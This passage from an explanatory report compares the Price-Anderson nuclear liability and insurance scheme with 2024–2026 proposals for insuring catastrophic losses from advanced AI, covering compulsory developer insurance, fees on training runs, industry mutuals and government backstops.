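| Left for Congress to consider | $0 | $0 | $13.7 billion |

Reactor owners pay their share only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). A full payment would take more than six years. This delay is hard on victims but makes the scheme cheap. If insurers held $15 billion in advance for nuclear accidents alone, and investors wanted a 10% annual return, the cost would be about $16 million a year per reactor, more than ten times the average site premium.

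The site insurance also had to overcome familiar problems, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 report to Congress lists as the possibility of a catastrophe, the lack of credible predictions, the small number of reactors and the limited premiums. Insurers dealt with these by each taking a small share of every site. If 20 insurers split a site equally, a full $500 million loss costs each of them $25 million. The premium is only 0.3% of the limit, so they evidently consider such a loss very unlikely.

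The government's commitment in the nuclear scheme is less firm than two descriptions of it suggest. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer, and Gregory Allen similarly places it behind the other two layers in his September 2026 paper for CSIS. Federal cover for large reactors effectively ended in November 1982, when there were enough reactors to fund the original limit without it. Congress has promised to act if an accident exceeds the present limit, but it hasn't specified in law where the money would come from.

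### Why the plant's owner is liable

The Act makes reactor owners take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public. After a severe release of radiation, they must also give up most of their legal defences. If a faulty valve causes a release that ruins a farmer's crops, the farmer can claim against the plant owner's cover without proving whether the valve maker, the builder or the plant's staff was at fault.

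Making a single company liable also benefits insurers. If the owner, the valve maker and the builder each had $500 million of cover from the same insurers, those insurers might owe $1.5 billion for one accident. With only one liable company, they can put all their capacity behind its policy. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers can't also owe for the loss through silent coverage.

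A similar rule for AI could settle the dispute over the wrong tax deadline, in which the app's maker, the model provider and the insurer each have reason to blame someone else. Insurers would also know whose policy to watch.

### What Three Mile Island cost

The largest test of the scheme was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Site insurance was then $140 million. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. Adjusters quickly advanced money to evacuated families for living expenses and asked them to return whatever they didn't spend. The families returned several thousand dollars. Insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 people and families.

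The accident showed that the scheme could pay small claims quickly. It didn't test the payments from other reactors' operators, because claims from an American accident have never exceeded the site's insurance.

The accident also raised doubts about whether an owner could afford to clean up its plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now requires $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to pay for cleanup. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers, provides it.

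### Compulsory insurance for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for developers of the most advanced models. These developers alone would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. They would be liable up to a cap even if they had not been negligent, and would have to insure that liability.

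Trout gives two main reasons for making the insurance compulsory. The first is the judgment-proof problem. The second is that the developers that get furthest ahead may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them act on the insurer's estimate instead of their own.

Trout also expects insurers to inspect developers and pay for safety research, as they have done for nuclear power. NEIL's members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects its own plants. When one utility's managers ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took those warnings to the company's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

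### A fee for each training run

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed that the government promise to pay for disasters too large for private insurers. In return, developers would pay a fee each time they trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

The fee would depend on the estimated risk. If a training run had a 0.1% chance of leading to a $1 trillion disaster, a fair fee would be $1 billion. At 0.01%, it would be $100 million. This would improve on the fees that nuclear plants paid for federal cover, which depended only on a plant's maximum power and not on how carefully its owner ran it.

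The estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the government would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expected 10% of the group to call a disaster likely and 30% did, those who called it likely would earn a bonus. In theory, respondents who expect most of the others to be honest earn the most by being honest themselves. But honest experts can still be wrong about something that has never happened, and a tenfold error in the estimate would change the fee tenfold.

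Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a formula that rewards broad support. A $4 million contribution from one company would attract no public money, while $1 million from each of four companies would attract $12 million.

### A mutual and a staged backstop

In July 2026 Trout and colleagues suggested a mutual in which the leading AI companies would insure one another against catastrophes. Ordinary insurers would take part but not supply most of the money. The government would cover losses beyond the private coverage, and could demand security measures, transparency and premiums in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from secret tests of whether a model helps people build weapons.

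Dattani (2026), one of the co-authors, argued the case again in September in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. Dattani expects a mutual to enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Dattani works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain business from such a scheme.

Trout and colleagues cite NEIL as a model, but NEIL's property insurance pays to clean up members' own plants. An AI mutual would mostly face claims from outsiders, so the closer precedent is the payment that all reactor owners make after an accident.

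Allen recommends building a similar structure in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and map which losses businesses can't insure. Congress would then decide which kinds of model failure qualify, how large the loss must be and which official certifies the failure. After a certified failure, private companies would bear roughly the first $500 million of losses, and charges on the industry would raise a sum in the low tens of billions before federal money was available. Allen takes these amounts from Trout and colleagues, who call the proportions in their diagram illustrative.

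Allen warns that a backstop without loss data would be "authorized in the dark". Congress took that risk with nuclear power in 1957, before the industry had any record of large accidents. The decision worked out, partly because no later accident was large enough to need the money.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that fears about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated, because existing policies pay some AI claims and a separate market will develop, as one did for cyber risk. Allen replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and so cost nothing. But a promise of public money can make companies less careful, or less willing to buy private cover, even in years when the government pays nothing.

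| Proposal | Who pays first | Who pays next | What triggers public money | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance (2024) | The developer's insurers, up to a cap | The government | A loss that private insurers can't cover | Insurers that inspect developers and test ideas for regulation |
| Fee for each training run (2024) | The government | Nobody | An AI disaster that the program covers | Fees, risk estimates and money for safety research |
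| Mutual for AI companies (July 2026) | Ordinary insurers and the mutual | The government | A loss above the private layers | Security measures, transparency and premiums |
| Staged backstop (September 2026) | Private companies, then the whole industry | The government | A certified model failure above a set loss | Industry money that pays before its own |

The nuclear method would reduce the cost of covering the shock in the worked example, a $2.5 billion loss with a 1% chance of happening each year. Covering that loss added about $260 million a year to premiums. Suppose model providers were liable instead, insured the first $500 million and paid the other $2 billion only after the event. The insurance would cost about $55 million a year, and the later payments would average $20 million a year. Almost all the saving comes from not holding the $2 billion in advance, so it depends on providers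 being able to pay after the event.

### Six ways to share the loss

Leung and colleagues compared six structures for losses from a shared model and listed them in the order they expect them to appear. The table matches their descriptions to the insurability criteria.

| Structure | Criterion it relaxes | What would set it off |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Indemnities from model providers | Bounded loss, but only for some legal costs | A claim that the provider's contract covers |
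| 2. Deployers using several models, with guarantees from providers | Independence | An outage, a worse model or a failed switch to a backup |
| 3. A captive or mutual | Acceptable premium | Members' claims from agreed types of AI incident |
| 4. A reinsurance pool | Independence and acceptable premium | Claims linked to one provider's failure |
| 5. Catastrophe bonds | Bounded loss, because investors take part of the tail | An outage, a withdrawn model or a set level of claims |
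| 6. A government backstop | Acceptable premium for losses beyond private capital | Official certification and a minimum insured loss |

Leung and colleagues intend the mutual in this table for deployers, unlike the one for AI companies, and expect mutuals to suit industries whose members use AI in similar ways. Hospitals, for example, could keep their ordinary AI losses in a mutual and buy reinsurance for the rest. But hospitals that all used the same model for the same task would also be the most likely to claim at the same time.

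Leung and colleagues' claim that a reinsurance pool helps with independence is also doubtful. In the worked example, pooling lowered the premium only when the other risks were unrelated to AI. A pool for AI losses alone would make it easier to raise money but wouldn't make the losses more independent.

Indemnities and backup models already exist. Leung and colleagues attribute the absence of the larger structures mainly to a lack of data and agreed triggers. They put the government backstop last because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to act, and they rate its moral hazard the highest of the six.

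### Official proposals by December 2026

The Trump administration was relying on existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks preferred liability suits to new AI rules. But American courts have not settled whether the developer or the user of a model pays for the harm it causes. Price-Anderson settles this in advance for reactors.

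On October 7, one House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. After Democrats won the November elections, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that many more bills would follow.

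*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows two other ideas from nuclear regulation. It would sort models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and place independent examiners inside AI companies. None of these American plans seems to include an insurance pool or a federal backstop.

In March 2026, four Chinese government agencies called for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance for priority technologies, including AI, according to CSIS. The agencies mainly want to speed up the use of these technologies, so the system may do less than Price-Anderson to make companies pay for one another's accidents.

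*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes a cheaper first step for the United States. The federal government already has insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and under the proposal it would have them do the same for severe AI scenarios. The estimates might be poor at first, but the exercise would show which insurers could not produce one at all.

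### How reactors differ from models

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. It accepts that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison, because they involve central control, physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, and argues that civilian nuclear power avoids this objection. Most of the objection still applies, however, because reactors also have physical limits and distinct accidents, which are a large part of what makes them insurable.

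Trout would make an AI model's developer liable, although a deployer that runs somebody else's model might seem a closer match to a reactor's owner, who runs a plant that another company usually designs. He argues that developers can prevent harm more cheaply than deployers, especially as models act with less human direction. This argument is persuasive when the developer also runs the model on its own computers, but weaker when a deployer has downloaded the model, altered it and removed its safeguards.

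Exclusive liability could also make deployers careless, because a deployer that victims cannot sue has less reason to pay for checks on its model's answers. Trout and colleagues note that the liable company could generally still recover money from others. A provider might therefore sue deployers that skipped basic checks, although this would bring back some of the litigation that the rule was meant to avoid.

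The physical separation of reactors matters even more, because a meltdown in Pennsylvania doesn't damage a reactor in Texas, whose owner can keep selling electricity to pay its share of the claims. Model providers have some weaknesses in common, and an accident at one could drive customers away from all of them.

Suppose three providers promise $10 billion each to a common fund. If one causes a $30 billion loss and goes bankrupt, the other two can still pay $20 billion. But if a shared weakness causes a $30 billion loss at each provider, the fund has at most $30 billion for $90 billion of claims. Nuclear power partly shares this problem. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's other reactors gradually stopped, and by May 2012 none was running.

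Reactors are also easier to keep in a scheme than AI companies. Reactor owners need a licence, so the regulator can refuse to let them operate without insurance. San Onofre 1 in California closed decades ago but still belongs to the pool. An AI company could merge, fail or move abroad within the six years that reactor owners have to pay, and a foreign developer that let anyone download its model might never join.

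Nuclear engineers can estimate how often accidents will happen by studying how pumps, valves and power supplies fail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 report puts the chance of damage to a reactor core at 5% over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together. Nobody has a similar estimate for a faulty model update. Even counting AI accidents would be difficult, since *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what qualifies as an insurable "AI incident".

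### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson say its liability cap subsidises nuclear power by sparing owners the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply, according to the Congressional Research Service, that victims get a secure source of money, perhaps sooner than through ordinary lawsuits, at little cost to taxpayers.

The lack of federal payments so far doesn't prove that there is no subsidy. If a reactor has a 0.01% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage above the liability cap, the cap is worth up to $5 million a year to an owner that could otherwise pay for that damage, even if the accident never happens.

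A liability cap is harder to defend for a rich AI company. If the nuclear cap of $16.3 billion applied to Anthropic, the company could keep most of its $131 billion while its victims went unpaid. Trout would avoid this by setting the cap well above what a developer could pay, and suggests that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would do little more to make developers careful. But Trout and colleagues now estimate that private insurers could cover at most about $50 billion, so compulsory insurance for $200 billion might be impossible to buy.

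Trout defends the cap partly because it keeps premiums affordable, but a policy limit can do that without capping what the company owes. Providers could insure the first $50 billion and remain liable with their own assets for the rest. Japan takes this approach with nuclear operators, whose liability has no cap. The Japanese government still had to support compensation after Fukushima, but the operator couldn't keep its own money while victims went unpaid.

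### Would a mutual make its members careful?

An AI mutual would give each member less reason to prevent its own accidents but a strong reason to inspect the other members. If three providers shared a $30 billion loss equally, the one that caused it would pay only $10 billion, and each of the other two would also pay $10 billion. Reactor owners have less reason to watch one another, because each pays only about 1% of the shared cost of another owner's accident.

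AI companies might find it harder than nuclear plant operators to share their safety problems with one another through a mutual insurer. Many electricity companies serve separate regions, so they lose little by doing this. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an inspector who could judge the safety of an unreleased model would also learn a good deal about how it worked. Independent inspectors with strict duties of confidentiality could help. The mutual would also have to charge careless members higher premiums or refuse to insure them, which might be awkward if one of them supplied a third of its money.

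### Losses above the limit

The nuclear scheme could leave many victims waiting for Congress to compensate them. Fukushima caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion, since the owners' payments would apply separately to each reactor. Congress could cover the rest, and would be under great pressure to do so for American families who had lost their homes. It might be less generous to foreign companies harmed by an American AI model.

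No scheme could compensate anyone for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. Trout points out that governments are as judgment-proof as companies against such a risk. A fee for each training run could still help, because developers would pay it before any disaster and could lower it by making their models safer. The fee would work as a tax on risk, and its value would depend entirely on how well the experts had estimated that risk.
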